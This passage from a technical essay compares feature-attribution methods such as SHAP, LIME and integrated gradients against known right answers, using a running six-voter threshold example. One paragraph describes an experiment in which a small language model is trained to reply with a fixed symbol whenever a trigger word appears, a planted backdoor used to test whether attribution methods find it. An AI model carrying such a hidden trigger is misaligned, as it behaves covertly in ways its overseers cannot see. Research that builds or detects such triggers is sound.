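This model depends on $x_2$, because when $x_1$ is 0, changing $x_2$ from −1 to 1 changes the label from sick to healthy. A faithful attribution must therefore give $x_2$ a nonzero score, but a doctor who concludes from that score that $x_2$ is linked to the disease will be wrong. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model can use a patient's sex to correct for this difference,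 even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) proposed replacing a linear model's weights with its activation pattern, the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Unlike the weights, which show how the output responds to each feature, the pattern shows which features vary with the output. In the clinic example, the pattern is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

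A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which both features contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor $-cs_1/s_2$ times the informative feature's weight, which is larger in magnitude whenever $|c|s_1$ exceeds $s_2$. If $w_1$ is the informative feature's weight, setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the squared error by $w_1^2c^2s_1^2$, and shuffling its values raises the error by twice as much. Tests that remove or shuffle features will therefore count a suppressor as important whenever the noise is correlated.

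The 2022 study tested how attribution methods treat suppressors. For each of five signal strengths, the researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A linear classifier could use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

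Only the signal pixels counted as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME and permutation importance (which shuffles one feature at a time) levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP scored higher, and the activation pattern came close to 1. The classifiers' own weights also highlighted the upper right corner, so even a perfect report of those weights would have scored below 1. LIME's low score therefore doesn't show that it misdescribed the classifiers.

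Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend the stricter standard. They argue that people use attributions to make scientific discoveries and to decide what to change in the world, and that crediting features unrelated to the target serves neither purpose. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the clinic example, a change in the disturbance changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together but does not affect the output.

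They are right about changes in the world, but editing only $x_2$ in the model's input will change the output. Association is the right standard for a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but faithfulness should be judged by what the model's output depends on. Their warning still applies when a hiring model has a faithful nonzero score for sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance or to remove the effect of sex from another feature, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

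### Measuring agreement

There are several ways to compare a list of attributions with the right answer. An exact top-$k$ match checks whether both lists have the same $k$ features at the top. Rank correlation compares the whole order, with 1 meaning that the orders are identical. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the sizes of the scores after rescaling them into two sets of shares, $p$ and $q$, that each add up to 1:

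$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}.$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when no feature has a positive share in both.

We take the Shapley scores with an all-no baseline as the right answer for the Council's all-yes vote. They are 0.233 for each large country, 0.150 each for the Netherlands and Belgium, and 0 for Luxembourg. The table compares four attributions with these scores. The divergence for the last attribution uses absolute values, because shares can't be negative.

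| Attribution | Germany, France, Italy | Netherlands, Belgium | Luxembourg | Top three match | Rank correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.235 each | 0.118 each | 0.059 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.032 |
| Right answer with slight noise | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.16, 0.15 | 0 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.0003 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg swapped | 0.233 each | 0.150, 0 | 0.150 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.150 |
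| Two signs reversed | 0.233 each | −0.150 each | 0 | Yes | 0.80 | 0 |

All four sets of scores pass the top-three test, including the one that gives Belgium's credit to Luxembourg, which has no power. A top-two test would be worse, because three countries tie for first place in the right answer and any choice of two would be arbitrary. Rank correlation is perfect for integrated gradients, since Luxembourg does come last, but lower for the nearly perfect noisy scores because they break ties. The divergence gives sensible results in the first three cases but can't detect the reversed signs.

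Analysts often take the absolute values of attribution scores so they can report each feature's share of the total. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a feature's fractional contribution as the absolute value of its score divided by the sum of all the absolute values. When Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium pass a motion with exactly twelve votes, Italy's marginal Shapley score is −0.179. Its fractional contribution is 16%, which no longer shows that Italy's vote counted against the motion. Dividing by the signed total instead keeps the signs but can distort the sizes, since scores of 0.5 and −0.4 become 5 and −4.

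Rescaling also hides how small the scores are, which matters because the Council's gradients are nearly zero. Averaging absolute values over many explanations also keeps random errors from cancelling. If each estimate of Luxembourg's score has a standard error of 0.018, the average absolute score will settle near 0.014, however many explanations we average.

Using the absolute values of the scores is reasonable when the right answer is only a list of features that matter, as in the 2022 suppressor study. When the right answer has signs, we should compare the signed scores first and report the largest score given to any null feature alongside our summary.

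### Repeating the test

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can behave differently between the training inputs, so their attributions can differ too. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with five random initialisations. Computing attributions for a thousand inputs on one network would not serve the same purpose, because all of them would reflect that network's peculiarities.

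The rule also needs to vary. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added numbers to photographs as watermarks that identified the class. They invented a dummy method that used only information about how the dataset was built. It did best on the watermarked photographs and worst on ordinary ones. Moving the important and null features between runs would expose a method that relies on their position.

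### Deletion and insertion curves

For most real models, nobody knows the right attribution scores, so researchers often use a deletion curve. They remove features in order of attribution, highest first, and record the model's output after each removal. A steep early fall in the output counts as a good result. They may also remove the lowest-ranked features first, and then the output should stay high for as long as possible. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds the highest-ranked features first. All these tests assume that the value used to replace a removed feature represents its absence, and that the model's response to partly empty inputs is a fair guide to its behaviour on complete ones.

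Such curves are uninformative where the output is flat, before it crosses the cutoff. With $k = 10$ and everyone voting yes, the probability stays at almost exactly 1 whichever vote we remove first. If we remove Germany's vote and then France's, the total falls to 9 and the probability drops almost to 0. It stays there regardless of the order in which we remove the other four votes.

The curve therefore shows only how many removals it took to cross the cutoff. The smallest possible number is two, and 60% of random orders cross in two. An order that starts with Belgium, Germany and Luxembourg gets the same curve as the correct order, even though it puts a null feature third. Using the vote total instead of the probability would reveal differences at every step, but it would reward methods for recovering the weights.

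### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt and colleagues' measure uses many sets of features instead of a single ordering of them. The analyst fixes a set size, draws random sets of that size, and replaces the features in each set with their baseline values. Faithfulness is the correlation, across these sets, between the fall in the output and the sum of the set's attributions.

We can calculate this for every set in the Council example, using the label of the all-yes vote and an all-no baseline. If we change only one country's vote at a time, the label never changes, so the correlation is undefined.

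| Countries removed together | Shapley scores | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Shapley scores look more faithful when we remove pairs, and integrated gradients look more faithful when we remove triples. The order reverses because the motion still passes after the removal of only one of the 20 triples (the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg), so the second comparison depends almost entirely on how little credit a method gives that group. Integrated gradients give it 29% and Shapley scores give it 30%, but the variation among the other groups also matters. Even the right scores can't reach a correlation of 1 here, because the measure assumes that effects add up, and near a threshold they don't.

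### Retraining after removal

A model may fail on altered inputs simply because they are unfamiliar. To avoid this problem, the retraining test ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) removes the features that the attribution method ranks highest from every case in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

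However, this measures what information remains in the data, which may differ from what the original model used. Suppose the three large countries always vote together and the model uses only Germany's vote. A faithful method ranks Germany first, but a model retrained without Germany's vote can use France's instead, so the accuracy doesn't fall. Removing a suppressor has the opposite effect. In the clinic example, removing $x_2$ and retraining lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%, so methods that credit $x_2$ do better on the test. Haufe and colleagues see this as a flaw in removal tests, though it is the correct result if the aim is to describe the model.

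The choice of which pixels to remove can also reveal the label. Li and colleagues made two versions of each image in the CIFAR-10 photograph collection, altering 70% of the pixels in both. Both versions had the centre altered, but one also had a small altered region at the edge whose position depended on the class. After retraining, accuracy was 0.66 without this clue and 0.88 with it, although both versions had lost the informative part of the picture.

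Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a further problem they call the sign issue. Part of a kite can get a negative score for the class "kite" if that part is stronger evidence for another class. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves such parts in place, and the new model can learn to recognise kites from them. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores avoids this but doesn't solve the problem of redundant features.

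They suggest keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest, and retraining the model, with higher accuracy indicating a better attribution. This tests only whether the method found useful features, not whether it found all of them. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they also tried retraining only its final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, which was about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

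On three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, the original test rated plain gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients worse than a random ranking. The new versions of the test consistently ranked integrated gradients first. Cai and colleagues take this as support for their tests, because they expected this result from theory. But if a test is chosen because it ranks integrated gradients first, its results can't also be evidence that integrated gradients are best.

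On SwinT, a larger network, integrated gradients did little better than a random ranking even under the new tests. Cai and colleagues suggest that this may be because the path has long flat stretches or because effects cancel. For example, effects cancel for $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both features get zero. Running the same tests on networks whose dependence on each feature is known would help show whether the problem lay in the attributions or the tests.

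## What tests with a known answer have found

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested the common attribution methods on networks trained or built to compute a known rule. Their rankings of the methods conflict. Plain gradients rank first in one study and fourth in another, and integrated gradients rank above Shapley scores on some rules but below them on others. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies define the right answer.

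### Responsibility in Boolean formulae

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, trained networks to predict the values of formulae that combine true-or-false variables. They generated ten random formulae for each size from 3 to 10 variables. Every network had 12 inputs, so at least two were null features, and all reached 100% accuracy.

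Their right answer is the degree of responsibility, an idea from the theory of causation. A feature's responsibility at a given input depends on the smallest group of other features that meets two conditions: changing some or all of the group leaves the label as it is, but changing the whole group and the feature together alters it. If this group has $k$ members, the feature's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. A feature that can change the label on its own needs no group, so its responsibility is 1. If no group meets the conditions, the feature's responsibility is 0.

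When all six countries vote yes, no country is decisive alone, but if Italy switched to no, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium would each become decisive. Each of these four therefore has $k = 1$ and a responsibility of 1/2. Italy has the same values because it would become decisive if France switched first, while Luxembourg has a responsibility of 0.

| Voters in favour | Label | Germany | France | Italy | Netherlands | Belgium | Luxembourg |
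|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Germany, France, Netherlands, Belgium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Germany, France, Netherlands, Luxembourg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Germany only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A feature and its smallest group together form a contrastive explanation, so responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains the feature. The features with nonzero responsibility are therefore exactly the relevant ones. Responsibility is a coarse measure among those features. For example, Germany and the Netherlands have the same responsibility in the first row, although Germany's vote is decisive in more settings.

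If each variable appears only once in a formula, two passes through it are enough to compute responsibility. One example is ($A$ AND $B$) OR $C$, with all three variables false. The first pass works upwards and counts how many variables must change to alter each part. "$A$ AND $B$" takes two changes, and the whole formula takes one, because changing $C$ is enough. The second pass works downwards and counts how many other variables must change along with each variable to alter the result. The count is zero for $C$, which scores 1. It is one for $A$ and for $B$, which must change together, so each scores 1/2. For other formulae, including the Council's rule, the researchers' only exact method is to go through the whole truth table.

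They rescaled each method's scores and the responsibilities into shares and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, where 0 is perfect agreement. These are the averages for formulae with ten variables:

| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
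| Shapley scores from random orders | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

The best-performing method, B-ReX, is the researchers' own. It estimates responsibility by splitting the features into blocks, masking combinations of blocks, and looking for the smallest combination that makes the output depend on a given block. It then gives that block a score of $1/(k+1)$ and repeats the search inside it. Its low divergence shows that it estimates responsibility well, but the other methods were not designed to estimate responsibility.

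### Baselines and sample sizes

For the all-yes vote, exact Shapley scores with an all-no baseline diverge from responsibility by only 0.008, compared with 0.048 for integrated gradients. The study found the opposite order, and the choice of baseline could explain why. Suppose no is −1, yes is 1 and the baseline is 0, which represents half a vote. Luxembourg's Shapley score then rises to 0.1, the same as the Netherlands', as an earlier section showed. With the same voting rule and standard, the divergence of the Shapley scores rises to 0.077, while that of integrated gradients stays at 0.048 because their shares don't change.

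The study used the default settings of the software library Captum, which uses a baseline of zero if the user doesn't supply one. The documentation for Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* gives the same default. But Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues don't say which numbers stood for true, false and "unassigned", the third value they allowed.

False may have been encoded as 0, with the number for "unassigned" as the baseline, since the results don't fit the two more obvious encodings. If false and the baseline were both 0, integrated gradients would give every false variable a score of zero. But when a formula of ANDs and ORs is false, only false variables have any responsibility, so the method would give credit only to the wrong variables. The average divergence of 0.075 is much too low for that, unless almost all the inputs made the formulae true. If false was −1 and true was 1, input-times-gradient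 scores would be the same size as plain gradients, but the two methods have very different divergences.

Shapley scores for XOR also depend on the baseline. When both variables are true, changing either one changes the output, so each has a responsibility of 1. With a baseline where both are false, both exact Shapley scores are 0, because each variable raises the output if it comes first and lowers it if it comes second. Averaging over all four possible inputs instead gives −1/4 each, which matches responsibility once the signs are dropped. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suggest that XOR makes Shapley estimates very sensitive to how the software samples. That may be true, but more samples wouldn't help with the all-false baseline, where the exact scores are 0.

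Sampling error is a more likely explanation for KernelSHAP's results. Captum's *KernelShap* uses 25 samples by default, according to its documentation, while 12 inputs have 4,096 possible masks. In principle, KernelSHAP and random orders estimate the same Shapley scores, so with the same baseline any gap between them must come from estimation error.

A second experiment in the same study shows how large this gap can be. It repeats a test from *Evaluation of post-hoc XAI approaches through synthetic tabular data* (2020), by Julian Tritscher and colleagues. Their datasets, published by the University of Würzburg, contain all 4,096 combinations of 12 Boolean features and list the relevant features for each. A feature is relevant if it decides the value of the operation it feeds into. For example, when one side of an AND is true and the other false, only the false side is relevant.

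Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues counted how often a method's top features were exactly the relevant ones. For AND, random orders succeeded on 88% of inputs and KernelSHAP on 7%. B-ReX usually came first here too, but for a formula that joins two XORs with an AND, it was right 64% of the time and the plain gradient 77%.

Critics of Tritscher's definition object that it has trouble with "true OR true", where changing either side alone has no effect. They think both sides matter, and responsibility gives each 1/2. This is a good reason to prefer responsibility when explaining a particular outcome, but it doesn't make responsibility the right standard for methods that measure something else.

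### One small step

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave the plain gradient its best result. For their tabular test, they trained a network to output 1 when

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6,$$

where each feature runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's correct score is the fall in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. Similarity is the overlap between the correct shares and the method's shares, so 1 is a perfect match.

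| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient is almost certain to lead in this test because a feature's slope multiplied by 0.01 is approximately the change in output over a step of 0.01, and rescaling into shares removes the 0.01. The test therefore confirms that a step of this size is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect. That is useful to know about a steep network, but it provides little evidence about methods that measure larger changes.

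For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the weighted sum is 0.765. The first feature contributes 0.5 of this, far more than the others, but its sine curve is flat at the top, so lowering the feature by one step barely changes the sum. If the network's output depends only on this sum, the correct shares are 1%, 66% and 33%. Yet setting the first feature to 0 would change the label, while setting the third to 0 would not.

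With a zero baseline, the Shapley shares for the label are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Their similarity to the supposedly correct shares is 0.51, compared with 0.99 for the gradient. Even equal shares for all three features would score 0.68. But an applicant who wanted to know why the model accepted them would learn more from the Shapley scores.

Unlike in the Boolean study, KernelSHAP can't blame its sample size. It again used 25 samples, but three features have only eight possible masks.

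The same researchers also tested networks on silhouettes of artificial birds, where the correct score for each part, such as a wing, is its occlusion score. The gradient's similarity to the correct scores was 0.378, almost the same as the 0.380 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. LIME had the lowest similarity, at 0.293, but its scores were the best at separating important pixels from randomly chosen ones, with a result of 0.932. The gradient scored 0.500 on that measure, the same as chance.

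Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different methods suit different kinds of data. Their results are consistent with this, but the size of the change made to the inputs also differed between the kinds of data, which could explain the results instead. Rerunning the tabular test with each feature set to 0 would help separate the two explanations.

### When the order of removal decides the winner

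Lee and colleagues provide no right answer for Boolean formulae in general because they found it difficult to choose a reference input. For pure AND and pure OR, they use a reference input with every feature false if the output is true, and every feature true if the output is false. They then share the change in output equally among the features that differ from the reference.

For an AND of ten features, the mean squared errors were:

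| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Shapley scores from random orders | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.355 | 0.187 |

If the ten truth values are random, scoring every feature zero gives an expected error of about 0.092. Input-times-gradient does no better on the handcrafted network, probably because the output is flat at most inputs. KernelSHAP's error is almost four times as large.

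KernelSHAP's error comes from using too few masks. Lee and colleagues, who ran Captum's version, point out that the method fits a linear model to a rule that is far from linear. Even so, a fit to all the masks would recover the exact Shapley scores, which here equal the right answer if the method uses the same reference input.

The perfect scores for integrated gradients are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. All ten features have the same weight, so splitting the credit in proportion to the weights gives the right answer. A test on the Council's rule would distinguish this split from the right answer, because the split would wrongly give credit to Luxembourg.

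The trained networks predicted the rule almost perfectly, with an average squared error of about 0.001, but the best attribution methods had about half the error that comes from scoring every feature zero. One possible reason is that nearly every explanation for AND starts from the all-true input, which is only one of 1,024 patterns. A network that got only this pattern wrong would have an average squared error of 0.004, but it would give the same output for every input, so there would be no change to attribute.

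Two other tests show how a small choice in the definition can decide which method performs best. In one, a yes-or-no feature acts as a switch that changes the weight of a continuous feature. For example, if the weight is 2 with the switch on and 1 with it off, a continuous feature of 3 produces an output of 6 when the switch is on. In the other test, the switch cancels the continuous feature, so it adds nothing where it would have added 3.

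Lee and colleagues find the right answer by removing the two features one after the other, starting with the continuous feature in the weight test and the switch in the cancellation test. The table lists the scores for the continuous feature first, then those for the switch.

| Test | Right answer | Right answer with the order reversed | Integrated gradients | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
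| Switch changes the weight | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 | 4.5, 1.5 |
| Switch cancels the feature | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, −1.5 |

The published errors for the handcrafted networks follow this pattern. In the weight test, the error is 0.000 for integrated gradients and 0.073 for Shapley values. In the cancellation test, it is 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.055 for Shapley values. Reversing the order of removal would change which method has the lower error in both tests, even with the same networks and attributions. The Shapley value lies halfway between the two possible answers because it averages over both orders.

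In Lee and colleagues' test on a language model, a different method, occlusion, did best. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a fixed symbol whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger word. In the version they trained most aggressively, occlusion gave that word all of the credit. Random-order Shapley scores gave it 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients do badly because there are no meaningful steps between one word and another.

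Occlusion suits this test well because a single word determines the reply. If the trigger word appeared twice, occlusion would credit neither copy. In the more lightly trained version, no method gave the trigger more than 8% of the credit.

### The rule or the network

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) also uses gradients as the correct answer, but takes them from the rule that generated the data rather than from the network. Its benchmark has three tasks, each with 20 features, of which five or six matter. A rule computes a score for each of three classes, random noise is added, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. To get a feature's correct attribution, the benchmark multiplies the slope of the winning class's score before the noise by the feature's value or its distance from the mean, then takes the absolute value.

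Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, is a version of input-times-gradient that first filters each gradient to emphasise directions common across the training data. The table shows the rank correlation with the correct attributions, averaged over test cases the network classified correctly.

| Method | Linear rule | Rule with curves | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
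| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

Input-times-gradient comes last or nearly last, even though the standard is itself an input-times-gradient score. The network's gradients must therefore differ from the rule's. In the sine test, where the standard came from the network, the gradient performed best by a wide margin.

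The network matched every training label, including the noisy ones, but was right on only 84% to 92% of new cases. It had memorised some of the noise, probably using features that the rule ignores. On the linear task, input-times-gradient gave these features 30% of the credit and AGOP-IxG gave them 7%. The lower number is closer to the rule, but it may be less faithful to the network. Measuring the influence of the ignored features on the network's label would show how much it relied on them.

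The labels can't fully determine the correct attributions either. Adding the same amount to all three class scores leaves every label unchanged, so training on labels can reveal only the differences between scores. If a feature had a weight of 2 in all three scores, it would never affect the label, but the standard would still credit it.

The correlations also have a ceiling well below 1. On the linear task, 15 of the 20 correct scores tie for last place at exactly zero. A method that ranks the other five features perfectly but gives these 15 small, unequal scores, as it would with almost any trained network, has a rank correlation of only 0.76. On the rule with curves, only two or three features have nonzero correct scores, so the ceiling falls to between 0.52 and 0.62. This lower ceiling accounts for most of the apparent drop in quality for SHAP and AGOP-IxG. LIME's drop is too large to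 be explained this way, but LIME uses a linear fit, which is a natural match only for the linear rule.

Katakam used the retraining test on real data, where the rule is unknown. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on an income dataset, though all five were within 2% of each other.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, found a clearer reversal. They first trained networks on a sum of four known curves, each depending on a different feature, plus a fifth feature with no effect. The outputs were continuous, with no threshold. They graded each method on how well its scores traced each curve, where 1 is perfect. Their own method scored 0.989, KernelSHAP 0.966 and integrated gradients 0.922.

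The next test used nine real datasets and a different standard, the change in the prediction when one feature returns to its baseline. Integrated gradients now came first or tied for first on every dataset. On the income data, the correlation was 0.986 for integrated gradients and 0.819 for KernelSHAP.

For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, integrated gradients and Shapley scores would both recover each function exactly, apart from a constant. The gap in the first experiment must therefore come from interactions that the network learned or from the attribution methods' settings. Caicedo and colleagues used 25 steps for integrated gradients and 50 background cases for KernelSHAP.

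### What explains the different rankings?

The table compares integrated gradients with the best available Shapley estimate from each study. An arrow shows whether a higher or lower number is better.

| Study and test | Right answer | Integrated gradients | Shapley estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, AND and OR | Responsibility | 0.075 ↓ | 0.175 ↓ |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, three sines | Effect of one small step | 0.642 ↑ | 0.601 ↑ |
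| Lee and colleagues, changing weight | Continuous feature removed first | 0.000 ↓ | 0.073 ↓ |
| Lee and colleagues, cancellation | Switch removed first | 0.175 ↓ | 0.055 ↓ |
| Katakam, linear rule | Slopes of the rule | 0.559 ↑ | 0.642 ↑ |
| Caicedo and colleagues, known curves | Shape of each curve | 0.922 ↑ | 0.966 ↑ |
| Caicedo and colleagues, income data | Effect of resetting one feature | 0.986 ↑ | 0.819 ↑ |

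Integrated gradients do better in four of these comparisons and Shapley scores do better in three. This count is a poor basis for choosing between them, because adding another test defined similarly to one of these would change it.

Every number in the six-voter example is exact, so which method scores better depends on how the right answer is defined, not on calculation errors. For the all-yes vote with an all-no baseline, Shapley scores are closer to responsibility than integrated gradients are. If the right answer is instead how much a very small change in each vote affects the smoothed model's output, integrated gradients match it perfectly and Shapley scores don't.

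Three of the studies also introduced a new method (B-ReX, AGOP-IxG and NObSP), and each method came first on its own study's main standard, apart from a few individual measures. The researchers may not have chosen the standard to flatter their method, since people who think responsibility is the right idea will naturally both build a tool to estimate it and use it to judge other tools. But a second group would need to test the three methods against other definitions before anyone could call them more faithful in general.

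Some differences do come from the methods or their settings. KernelSHAP did worse than sampling random feature orders in both studies that compared them, although both methods estimate the same scores. An analyst with a dozen features should therefore raise Captum's default of 25 samples, or evaluate every mask if the model is fast enough. Input-times-gradient did badly under several definitions because, whatever the standard, it gives zero to any feature whose value is 0 and to every feature where the output is flat.

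## Using a score to predict what happens when a feature changes

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a bank that refuses someone credit to list the principal reasons. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders typically score the features with SHAP or LIME and name those that score highest. Applicants may well read the list as advice on what to change. Auditors sometimes take a score near zero as evidence that a model ignores something it shouldn't use, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Both are using scores for one input to predict the model's output for another.

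A feature can have a high score even when changing it alone would not change the outcome. In the six-voter example, when all six countries vote yes, Germany's Shapley score with an all-no baseline is 14/60, the joint highest. But if Germany alone switches to no, the total falls from 17 to 13 and the motion still passes.

Suppose the Council had a different rule, under which Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands must all agree, along with Belgium or Luxembourg. This is also a threshold function, with weights 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and cutoff 9. When everyone votes yes, Germany is decisive if it joins last (10/60 of the orders) or if only Belgium or only Luxembourg comes after it (2/60 each). Its score is again 14/60, but this time its departure defeats the motion. Someone who knows only Germany's score therefore can't tell whether the motion would still pass without it.

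### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity affects every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline cases. Linearity, as the paper defines it, means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

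The theorems also require a rich class of possible models. For each model, the class must contain others that behave the same way near the input but follow various straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks with piecewise linear units meet this condition. The feature must also vary continuously, and some baseline cases must lie outside the range of changes in question.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether raising an applicant's income slightly would raise the model's output or lower it. The analyst sees only the scores and picks an answer, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is true. Each is calculated for the least favourable model in the class. The main theorem is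 that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1.$$

An analyst who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 + 1/2, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The proof changes the model's output at points away from the input. Suppose the output depends only on income, measured from 0 to 1. The applicant's income is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. The table gives the outputs of two possible models, which follow straight lines between the listed incomes.

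| Income | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

By completeness, income scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in both models. A small raise helps the applicant in model A and hurts in model B. Since the scores are identical, the analyst must answer "lower" with the same probability $h$ for both. Specificity is then at most $1-h$ and sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1. We could also give income any other score in either model by changing the model's output at income 0, without affecting its behaviour near the applicant. The general proof uses the same construction for any two behaviours the analyst might want to distinguish.

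This is a worst-case result. A method that gave the right answer for 99% of the networks a bank might realistically train would still fail the test, because one bad model is enough. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the scores alone, but it doesn't show how often the scores mislead people in practice.

### Simple models and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for failures that occur on average. They considered the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

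The proof leaves out the baseline average of $x$, so it holds only when that average is zero. Then the slope is positive once $a$ exceeds $1/n$, which is at most 1/2, but the score is positive only once $a$ exceeds a value of at least 2. The slope and the score therefore have different signs whenever $a$ is between 1/2 and 2, which happens 29% of the time. But with $n = 2$ and a fixed baseline of 0.8, their signs differ only about 2% of the time. The score's sign predicts the effect of small changes much better when the baseline is close to the input.

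They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They checked whether the scores could predict which direction gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

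These tests favoured local methods because they used fairly small changes. The image results for SHAP are also hard to interpret, because the software removed pixels in blocks while the test changed them one at a time. Still, applicants and auditors often ask about small changes, and the failures occurred in ordinary trained networks, so they aren't confined to models built to cause them.

### What survives when the model is increasing

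In the much more restricted class of threshold functions with positive weights, raising a feature never lowers the output, so an applicant knows whether to raise or lower it without a score. Model B is impossible in this class, and the Shapley score supports a few inferences about what happens when we reset a feature to its baseline value.

Suppose feature $i$ has a lower value in the baseline than in the input, and $m$ features differ between the two. Feature $i$'s contribution is never negative, whichever features come before it. It comes last of the $m$ features in $1/m$ of the orders, and its contribution is then exactly the effect of resetting it alone. Its score must therefore satisfy

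$$\phi_i \geq \frac{1}{m}\left[f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ reset})\right].$$

If resetting the feature changes the label from 1 to 0, the bracket is 1 and the score is at least $1/m$. This gives four cases:

| Shapley score for the label | Effect of resetting the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never changes the label, whichever other features we also reset |
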